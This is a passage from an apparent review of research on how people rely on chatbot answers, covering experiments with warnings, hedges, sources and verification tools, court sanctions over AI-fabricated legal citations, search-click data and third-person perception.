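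After participants answered each question, Yazan and colleagues asked them how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. The study therefore recorded something close to doubt about a specific answer, whether the person checked that answer, and the person's final choice. No other experiment described here has all three for the same person and the same answer. The difficulty rating predicted disagreement with the chatbot more strongly than anything else the study measured, but it only modestly predicted a visit to an ordinary website. Since participants gave the rating after they had answered, some may have called a question difficult because they had just found the chatbot to be wrong. The ratings also did not distinguish well between wrong and right answers. When perceived difficulty rose by one standard deviation, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were divided by about 6.5, and the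 odds of accepting a right one by about 4.7.

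## Experiments that raise doubt and test whether reliance falls

People who report more trust in chatbots also follow more wrong answers, but researchers mostly asked about trust after the task, so this correlation doesn't show that doubt keeps people from following wrong answers. Ability could also explain the correlation, since someone who can solve a puzzle alone will reject a wrong answer and may trust the chatbot less for giving it.

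Experimenters can avoid both problems by creating the doubt themselves. If they randomly assign who reads a message about AI's failings, the readers and non-readers will have much the same skills, habits and earlier opinions. If the readers then report less trust in AI than the non-readers but follow just as many of its wrong answers, that is direct evidence of a gap between stated and enacted skepticism.

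A message that raises doubt about AI could make people say they trust it less. It could also make them follow fewer of a chatbot's answers, including the right ones, which is a change in bias. Or it could make them follow fewer wrong answers and as many right ones as before, which requires higher sensitivity.

### Discrediting AI as a source

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) measured both trust in AI and the influence of one misleading article. Their first experiment had 603 US adults. A control group read an article about a retiring radio host, and the others read a one-sided article arguing for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The researchers had produced the economics article with ChatGPT, and its byline named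 either ChatGPT or a human author.

Before reading the article, one of the groups with the ChatGPT byline read a 174-word explanation of why AI-generated text can be biased or false. Psychologists call an advance warning that gives reasons an inoculation. Another group read a passage praising AI systems, and a third saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated content on scales from 0 to 10.

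The inoculation lowered trust in AI content but had no detectable effect on agreement with the article's position. The disclaimer and the praise did not reliably change trust or agreement. The article was about as persuasive when attributed to ChatGPT as when attributed to a person.

The second experiment had 620 participants and used a new article full of invented experts and statistics. The inoculation was longer and now covered AI's tendency to invent evidence. Another group read the article and then a 77-word debunking, which reported that a fact-check had found some of the article's arguments misleading and listed criticisms of the theory. A further group got both the inoculation and the debunking. The table compares each group with people who read the same article under ChatGPT's name and got no intervention. Spearing and colleagues published the effects of 0.25 and 0.36, and the others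 are calculated from their test statistics.

| Intervention | Drop in trust in AI (standard deviations) | Drop in agreement with the article (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation, first experiment | 0.43 | 0.07, within the range of chance |
| Inoculation, second experiment | 0.38 | 0.25, within the range of chance |
| Debunking, second experiment | No reliable change | 0.36 |
| Both, second experiment | 0.72 | 0.65 |

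Debunking made people agree less with this article but did not clearly change what they thought of AI, which is roughly the opposite of what inoculation did. Only the group that received both showed no statistically significant difference from people who had never read the article, and even in that group the evidence that the article had no remaining influence was weak.

The second experiment is weak evidence that the two interventions differ in their effect on agreement. The debunking's effect was statistically significant and the inoculation's just missed significance, but the two effects did not differ significantly from each other. Averaged over both experiments, the inoculation's estimated effect was a drop in agreement of about 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.35. General doubt may well have weakened the article's influence a little, but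 it clearly changed people's beliefs about tax cuts less than their opinion of AI.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Readers who learn that AI text is sometimes false still don't know whether the article they're reading is false, and the study didn't give participants a way to check. Discounting the article slightly is a reasonable response, so a small effect doesn't prove that people ignored their doubts.

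The experiments also differ from ordinary chatbot use. Participants had not asked a question, and their agreement with a statement about tax policy partly reflected views they already held. Every article about economics was misleading, so the results can't show whether the combined intervention would also have made people doubt a sound article.

### One-line warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's familiar two-sentence warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, choosing between two diagnoses each time. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the diagnosis they had not chosen was correct, and could change their answer. About half saw the warning displayed prominently with the explanation.

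Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it. The warning was meant to make people more careful, so the difference was in the unintended direction, but it is tiny and well within chance. Blanchard and colleagues' review confusingly says that the warning "did not significantly increase advice-taking".

The trial's results are also consistent with a sizable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so for a student with a 15.3% chance of switching, the warning could have changed that chance to between about 8% and about 32%.

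Kıyak and colleagues think the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a warning could hardly lower it. They point out that students moved toward the advice about half as much as people did on average in earlier advice experiments. But the students had just committed to a diagnosis, and the researchers had written each case to fit both options, so even a student who found ChatGPT credible might have seen no reason to switch. Because both options fitted, no advice was plainly wrong, and the trial can't measure overreliance, only reliance.

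Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not (p = 0.059). If that difference is real, the warning made some students think harder without changing their decisions.

In the experiment by Nahar, Seo and colleagues on genuine and fabricated text, a warning did help readers detect fabrications, without significantly changing how truthful they found genuine passages. However, a reminder to look for errors is more useful to someone who is already looking, and these readers' only task was to judge the text, whereas the medical students had a patient's case to think about.

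Longer training doesn't fully protect people from chatbot errors either. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy program worked through six invented cases with optional help from GPT-4o, which about 70% of them used. Physicians offered GPT-4o suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free suggestions. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

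### Less reliance on everything

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave participants both right and wrong advice, so their results separate bias from sensitivity. They recruited 400 people for two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two questions about how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The LSAT advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

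One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw words highlighted in red or pink where the model had given its chosen token a low probability. A fourth saw the reasoning without its conclusion, so participants had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers LSAT questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer, with sensitivity and bias calculated from the published rates.

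| Advice on LSAT questions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance, and so did leaving out the conclusion. People also followed less of the right advice in both cases, though those drops could be due to chance. The disclaimer seems to have done better, since people followed less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the right advice. It was the only intervention that significantly improved the researchers' main measure, the ratio of the two follow rates (p = 0.04).

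This result calls for caution because it was the only significant one among the twelve comparisons of that ratio that Bo and colleagues made across the two tasks and several definitions of reliance. The disclaimer had no such benefit for the jars, and the interventions did not significantly change how many LSAT questions people ended up getting right. The tasks may have differed because participants were not supposed to consult outside sources. Without them, someone told to verify a logical argument can still reread it, but a photograph of a jar offers little to check.

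The jar questions give the clearest example of people relying less on both good and bad advice. Among people who saw plain advice, 91% moved at least slightly toward advice that was better than their own estimate, and 85% moved toward advice that was worse. When the final calculation was missing, the figures were 67% and 57%. Sensitivity barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.26, while the bias toward accepting shrank from −1.19 to −0.31. Many participants apparently skipped the arithmetic and kept their first guess, which lowers overreliance without improving their judgment of the advice.

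Highlighting also lowered stated trust, as people rated the advice less accurate and less helpful. The weakness of highlighting is that a low token probability often reflects a choice of wording. A model may split probability between "big" and "large" when the fact itself is not in doubt, or assign high probability to every word of a false claim. Participants saw a color key for "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but no explanation of how the researchers had determined either.

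Two other results bear on the gap between what people say about chatbots and what they do. More frequent chatbot users rated the advice higher but did not rely on it more. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong decision about the advice than after they made the right one, so their confidence was a poor guide to which decisions they should recheck.

### Doubt about a kind of question

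A warning can describe where an AI system tends to fail, which is more specific than "AI makes mistakes" but broader than a warning about one answer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people given such descriptions in an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues detected errors better and relied on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. People can use these descriptions to decide which answers to examine. But someone has to know the system's weaknesses first, and these are hard to list for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject, and they change with each new model.

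People may also already doubt chatbots on certain subjects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that varied the subject, a kind that Blanchard and colleagues had found missing. They showed each of 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, either correctly or incorrectly. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dosage of a blood pressure drug.

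Participants rated the medical answers slightly less accurate than the others. Among those who also saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, the averages were 3.60 out of 5 for medicine, 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for mathematics. This fits category-based doubt, but each subject had only one question, and only the medical answers ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional. That advice alone could explain such a small difference. The researchers measured opinions of the chatbot and didn't ask anyone to act on an answer.

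### Hedges and contradictions in a single answer

A chatbot can also hedge its answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search assistant. Half of these answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and for others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but". One group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

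First-person hedges reduced overreliance without lowering overall accuracy. When the assistant was wrong, participants who sometimes saw first-person hedges answered 47.8% of questions correctly, compared with 33.0% of those who saw no hedges. When it was right, the two groups did about equally well (90.2% and 88.5%). Signal detection sensitivity was 1.24 with first-person hedges and 0.76 without. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

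This is surprising because the researchers had assigned the hedges at random. Hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong, so participants couldn't use the hedges to identify which answers to reject. But a hedge could prompt them to check, and participants reported searching the web more often for answers with a first-person hedge (34.1%) than for the other answers they saw (23.0%). The group was also more accurate when the assistant gave a wrong answer without a hedge, getting 43.6% of those questions right. Seeing hedges on some answers may have made people more careful with all of them.

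First-person hedges changed participants' behavior more than their general opinion of the assistant. The hedges lowered confidence in its answers and willingness to use it again, but ratings of its trustworthiness stayed almost the same (3.86 out of 5, against 3.90 without hedges). In the economics experiments, by contrast, inoculation changed people's general opinion of AI much more than it changed their agreement with the article.

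Hedging at random would be a bad policy for a chatbot that is usually right. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, adding one lowered users' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions the assistant got right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% on those it got wrong. If the same effects held for a chatbot with an error rate of 5%, hedging 100 answers would cause about eleven user mistakes and prevent less than one. First-person hedges did less harm, but they would still cause more mistakes than they prevented. To be useful, hedges have to match the chance of an error, as they did in the wording that Steyvers and colleagues simulated.

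Warren and colleagues' experiment shows how people respond to confidence labels that don't track accuracy. Participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled high confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low confidence at 3.62, whether the answers were right or wrong. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about as much, even though the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust, although a wrong answer labeled high confidence reduced trust in the chatbot more than one labeled low confidence.

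In interviews for the same project, people interpreted confidence scores differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already done the checking, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

Errors sometimes show in the answer itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight hard questions, along with answers from a fictional chatbot named Theta. Three of the twelve explanations that Theta could give for a wrong answer contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, make the share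 roughly half.

Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent, and still agreed with 69.7% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves and refuted the answer. Noticeable contradictions seem to create the output-based doubt that Blanchard and colleagues describe. However, the contradictions arose naturally in three questions, and participants may have agreed less often because those questions were easier.

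### Sources and checking tools

Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table again adds sensitivity and bias, calculated from the published rates. Agreement includes cases where people would have given the same answer without Theta.

| Theta's reply | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
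| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Sensitivity is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Sources raised sensitivity by making people agree with Theta more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

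Sources reduced overreliance without making people more doubtful in general. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and they judged the answer better justified. Like the bonus and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment, sources probably helped by giving some people a better answer.

Of the 308 participants, 189 opened none of the links, and 45 opened at least one for all four answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, even though the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. Those who saw links but opened none were right 24.2% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who clicked.

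Links can also raise trust without any checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw random citations, which were pages found for earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

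Participants in that experiment checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and hovering over a citation number to see a web address counted as a check. They reported less trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of low trust, which fits the idea that doubt leads people to verify. But participants could equally have lost trust after seeing an irrelevant address. The researchers planted no wrong answers, so the experiment measured trust rather than overreliance.

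People also overstate how much they use sources. In the experiment with hedged medical answers, participants said they had based between 64% and 72% of their final answers on their own reading of the linked sources, depending on the group, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35% of the questions. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer."

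Chatbot designers could build in a one-click check. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each person asked it one question and got a false answer, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found these claims more credible when the assistant's style was more conversational.

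Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some could choose whether to press it, while others had to press it before continuing. The icon alone didn't help. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claim. Unlike the icon's general warning, the button gave people a verdict on the answer in front of them, much as the debunking did in the economics experiment.

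Nearly half of the participants who had the option to check pressed the button, far more than opened Theta's links for a typical answer. They were testing a new product and had asked only one question, so people would probably press it less often in a chatbot they use every day. A compulsory check would reach people who wouldn't choose it, but if 5 answers in 100 are wrong, users would also have to check the 95 right ones. Every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether pressing the button also lowers people's trust in right answers.

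## Reliance observed outside the laboratory

In most experiments, researchers plant the errors and participants know that someone is watching. Neither is true of records of people's everyday work. These records are weaker evidence about whether people doubt a chatbot's answers than about whether they check them, because nobody asked how much they trusted the chatbot.

Court filings are the most detailed records of this kind. A lawyer or litigant signs the document, an opponent motivated to find mistakes reads it, and a judge may then explain in writing what went wrong, sometimes after questioning the filer under oath. The stakes are high, and checking whether a cited case exists usually takes a few minutes. According to the inequality for when checking is worthwhile, even slight doubt should be enough to make a lawyer check.

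### A list of failures

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court cases involving AI fabrications to find out whether they were really a problem. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had made up, typically a citation to a case that doesn't exist. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 1,455 entries on May 17, 2026, and 2,334 by November 23, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) for the later count. A separate UK count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

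Most entries worldwide involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The only detailed breakdown, from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, covers the United States. Of the 1,492 US entries as of October 12, people without a lawyer accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). These shares don't show which group is more careless, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. People representing themselves often can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know how to look up a case.

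The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Part of the fall may only reflect the time it takes to find cases. If the quarters are based on decision dates, 944 of the 2,334 cases were decided before 2026 and 1,406 by the end of March. The mid-May list had only 49 more entries than that, although about half of the second quarter's 435 cases should have been decided by then. The list therefore seems to have been missing roughly 175 decisions, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

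### Filers who knew the risk

An early case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. According to Charlotin's summary, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal precedents. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which they had also obtained from ChatGPT. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the fake cases instead of withdrawing them.

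Charlotin lists a few earlier cases, but this one was reported around the world. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he "naively assumed" at the time that the story would stop many lawyers from making the same mistake.

A sanctions order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), is better evidence than publicity that a particular lawyer had heard the warning. In June 2023 the law firm Butler Snow emailed all its lawyers that a language model's output could look perfectly researched but be wholly inaccurate. The lawyers needed written permission to use such tools for research and had to check every result by traditional methods. In May 2025 Matthew Reeves, a partner at the firm, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points and added them to two motions without looking them up. Five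 citations were false. Reeves told the court that he had known about the firm's limits on AI and had not followed them.

Reeves had first used ChatGPT to look up diets, family trips and colleges, and later for background research at work. If those answers had seemed fine, he may have thought a false citation unlikely, but the order doesn't record how likely he thought one was. His colleague William Cranford signed and filed both motions. Cranford proofread the additions but didn't check whether the cases existed, because he didn't normally check citations from his supervisors. He also didn't know the citations came from ChatGPT, so his mistake was to rely on Reeves.

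The court publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Judge Anna Manasco cited the firm's repeated internal warnings as a reason for going beyond a fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025).

Steven Feldman, a lawyer in New York, gave a court another false quotation after a lawyer had caught his earlier ones. According to Judge Katherine Polk Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Feldman filed a brief in June 2025 that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. A co-defendant's lawyer sent him a list of the errors, and the court ordered him to explain himself. In his reply, Feldman argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*, and he attributed to that decision a passage that actually came from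 an article about the case.

In July the court warned Feldman that new technology did not excuse him from verifying his citations. Three weeks later he submitted another brief that cited another nonexistent case. He had meant to cite a real one, and checking would have taken moments because the correct citation was already in earlier filings, including his own. He also knew by then that the judge was reading every citation. In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment against his client. She wrote that Feldman "was not dissuaded by Court orders or the threat of sanctions", in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

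Feldman claimed to have checked the first brief. He testified that he had no time to visit a law library with a professional database, so he ran the brief through AI programs three times, which was probably when the errors were introduced. Failla found this account incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never properly verified them. Even on his own account, Feldman had used one program to check for another's mistakes and had not read the cases himself.

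A Delaware lawyer with expertise in AI had a similar failure. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) describes in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* how Richard Rollo signed a brief in January 2026 that contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of an AI search tool, according to Brinsa in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The firm had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. He may have believed that they had dealt with the risk, rather than seeing it and ignoring it.

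His first correction is harder to excuse. The day after the other side pointed out the errors, Rollo filed a new version that removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but kept the statements. The brief still cited one real decision for a principle that the decision never states. A quick search would confirm that the decision exists, but only someone who read it would find the problem. The court later ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. It didn't send him for training in AI ethics because he had already taken several courses and helped run the firm's own.

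Filers' later statements are poor evidence of what they believed when they filed, because someone facing sanctions has reason to plead ignorance or blame a colleague. Brinsa also describes a US government lawyer who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that an AI platform had produced the errors. The documents in these cases are more reliable, and they show that Reeves and Feldman knew about the danger before they filed and that neither looked up the cited cases. A stated–enacted gap can therefore occur even when the stakes are high and checking is easy, but the documents don't show how common it is.

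### The missing denominator

A rate needs two numbers, the failures and everything that could have failed. Charlotin's database has only the first. Lawyers who used a chatbot, found a false citation and deleted it don't appear in it, nor do those whose fabrications nobody noticed. The number of listed cases can be written as

cases = N · u · e · f

where N is the number of filings prepared with AI, u the share that nobody checks properly, e the chance that an unchecked filing contains a fabrication, and f the chance that someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Only u measures how careful people are.

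By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, almost fifteenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted filings tripled, and that the share of filings with fake cases that were caught and listed rose tenfold because opponents had learned to look for them and Charlotin had started his list. If lawyers had checked their filings as often as before, the count would have risen thirtyfold, so a fifteenfold rise would mean that the share of AI-assisted filings left unchecked had halved. Other equally plausible numbers would imply that lawyers had become more careless.

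AI use in law is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The Alabama court inferred from the continuing cases that fines and reprimands were not deterring lawyers. That may be right, but cases could also continue because more lawyers are using AI, even if the fines have made most of them more careful.

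The recent fall is just as ambiguous. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools, which would lower e even if nobody checked more. He also told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That impression is reasonable given how many documents courts receive, but it too depends on a total that nobody has counted.

A list of lawyers who knew the risk and still filed fake citations does not show that knowing makes no difference. Suppose that 95% of lawyers have heard that chatbots invent cases, and that knowing this cuts their chance of filing a fake citation from 5 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 lawyers, 95 who had heard the warning would file one, along with 25 who hadn't. Nearly 80% of the offenders would have known the risk, even though the warning was very effective. Measuring its effect requires comparing how often informed and uninformed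 lawyers file fake citations, and there may now be few uninformed lawyers left to study.

In the Alabama case, Butler Snow paid another firm to review the Alabama federal court filings of the lawyers involved since April 2023. The review, by 28 lawyers, covered more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Fake citations were therefore rare in this group's work. But the lawyers swore that, apart from the two motions, they had never used a public chatbot to find authorities for a court, so the review provides almost no evidence of how often they checked a chatbot's answers.

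AI-assisted filings are difficult to count directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* says in its title that proving it "is another matter". Brinsa mentions a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints that opened civil cases in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. Research like this could eventually estimate N, but u would remain unknown because a carefully checked filing looks the same as an unchecked one that happens to contain no errors.

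Court filings also differ from everyday chatbot use because lawyers for other parties check them, which is how the errors in the Alabama, New York and Delaware cases were found. When someone asks a chatbot about a tax deadline, no opponent checks the answer, so a mistake can go unnoticed and unrecorded.

### Clicks and chat logs

Browsing records include the occasions when people did nothing, so they can be used to calculate how often people act. In July 2025 Pew Research Center published an analysis of Google searches made that March by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and on 15% when there was none. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages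 with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% figure is good evidence that people rarely open the sources a summary cites, but weak evidence that they believe the summary. Some may skip the summary, possibly because they distrust it, and distrust was common in Pew's poll on AI summaries. Others may already know roughly what the answer should be. People who doubt the summary may also check an ordinary result or run a new search, and neither counts as a click on a cited source. When little depends on the answer, as with an actor's age, even someone who doubts it has no reason to click.

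A click doesn't necessarily mean that someone doubts the summary, because people also open links to read more, to buy something or to find a phone number. The comparison between pages with and without summaries is also limited because Google doesn't show summaries at random, and questions that a short paragraph can answer would lead to fewer clicks anyway. To connect clicks with belief, researchers would need to know what the person wanted, whether the summary was right and what the person did with the answer.

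Chat logs could supply some of the missing evidence, since they contain the question, the answer and the user's response. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that traces such as revised answers and consulted sources may reveal more about skepticism and checking than final decisions do, but they found few direct studies of people using organizations' AI advisors in real settings. A researcher could count how often users write "are you sure?" or point out a mistake. This would measure the doubt users express to the chatbot, but asking the same chatbot again doesn't verify the answer, and a user may accept whatever it replies. Chat logs also don't record checks made elsewhere, so they can't distinguish a user who verified the answer on a government website from one who simply believed it.

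## Third-person perception, from mass media to chatbots

Reports of lawyers who cited cases invented by chatbots give readers many examples of other people trusting a chatbot too much. Readers who conclude that this mainly happens to others could tell a pollster that chatbots are unreliable and still see no need to check the answers they get themselves. This possible explanation for the gap between people's stated doubts and their behavior depends on third-person perception, the belief that others are easier to influence than oneself. Communication researchers have studied this belief since the 1980s, mostly for news, advertising and violent entertainment, but have applied it to chatbots for only a few years.

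### Davison's two claims

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison introduced the idea in 1983, in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. He traced his interest to a story he heard around 1950 about the battle of Iwo Jima. The Japanese had used leaflets to tell Black American soldiers that Japan had no quarrel with them and that they should give up or desert. Nothing suggested that the leaflets had changed any soldier's mind, but the army withdrew their unit the next day. Later, West German journalists told Davison that newspaper editorials had little effect on people like themselves and him, but influenced ordinary readers quite a lot.

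Davison claimed that people expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves, and that this expectation can lead them to act, as it may have led the officers at Iwo Jima to move their men. The first claim could be true even if the second were false. Researchers now use "third-person perception" for the belief alone and "third-person effect" for the belief together with the attitudes and actions said to follow from it.

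Davison's own evidence was slight. He ran four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each, about a theme in a campaign for governor, television advertising for children, the results of early presidential primaries, and presidential campaign messages. Each time, participants on average thought others were more influenced than they themselves were. Even a random sample of 30 people would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

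Davison also drew on old opinion polls. *The Third Person Effect* (2007), a blog post with long extracts from his paper, includes an example from 1945. In two US polls, nearly four in five people said that the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes toward Jews in the United States. In one of the polls, over half expected other people's attitudes to change. The answers fit the hypothesis, but both could be accurate, because if about a fifth of people changed their attitudes, anyone who expected some other people to change was right. Davison left open whether people overestimate the influence on others or underestimate the influence on themselves.

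### Measuring the difference

Researchers usually ask each person how much a message influences other people and how much it influences them, often on a scale from 1 to 7. As *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* explains, they then typically subtract one rating from the other:

third-person perception = perceived influence on others − perceived influence on self

Suppose a researcher asks four people to rate how easily a chatbot's wrong answer would mislead them and how easily it would mislead others. The ratings in this example are invented.

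| Respondent | Others | Self | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Carla | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Ana and Ben have the same score, although Ana thinks wrong answers easily mislead everyone, including her, and Ben thinks they rarely mislead anyone. Ana therefore has a good reason to check what a chatbot tells her and Ben doesn't, but a reader couldn't tell this from the difference alone. Dev's negative score is an example of first-person perception, the belief that something influences oneself more than others.

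The wording of the questions matters too. Perloff and Shen reviewed the research since 1983 in *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It*. In *Another Point of View* (2023), a set of responses to that review, Julie Andsager cites their remark that the word "effects" discourages people from admitting that media have influenced them. She also reports their suggestion to ask instead what people took away from a message, or whether it made them think differently.

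Asking people about both themselves and others could also lead them to draw a contrast they would not otherwise draw. Two researchers tested this in 1996 by asking some participants only about themselves, some only about others and some about both. Participants gave similar estimates whether they answered one question or both, so asking the questions together does not seem to create the difference.

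### How large the difference is

The perceptual claim has held up well. *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* reports early surveys in two midwestern US cities, in which almost 90% of respondents thought the mass media influenced them less than it influenced other people. Respondents with more education saw a greater influence on others, but their view of the influence on themselves differed less.

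A meta-analysis published in 2000 pooled 121 results from 32 studies and found an average effect of r = .50. By the usual conversion for two groups of equal size, this is a difference of about 1.15 standard deviations. If ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, people would rate the media's influence on others about 1.7 points higher than its influence on themselves. The difference was larger among college students and in non-random samples, so the average probably overstates it for the general public.

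A larger meta-analysis from 2008, *Understanding the third-person perception*, used 372 results from 106 studies. It found that the difference was robust and did not depend on how researchers carried out their studies. The best predictor of its size was whether people considered it desirable to be influenced. For example, adolescents thought that pro-smoking advertisements influenced others more than themselves, but thought the opposite of anti-smoking advertisements.

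If people want to look good, they should readily admit that a good message influences them, but two earlier meta-analyses found no first-person perception for desirable messages. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, suspected that the questions were ambiguous. Someone who dislikes rap may report that a rap song against violence had little influence on them, even though they agree with its message. The researchers therefore reanalyzed only the studies of advertising, whose main purpose is to persuade.

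For undesirable advertisements, people rated the influence on others 0.83 standard deviations higher than the influence on themselves (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.94). For desirable ones, they rated the influence on themselves 0.47 higher (0.24 to 0.70). A separate analysis of public service announcements, such as warnings about health risks, also found first-person perception, but of only 0.16 (0.04 to 0.27). On the same 7-point scale, these differences would be about 1.2, 0.7 and 0.2 points.

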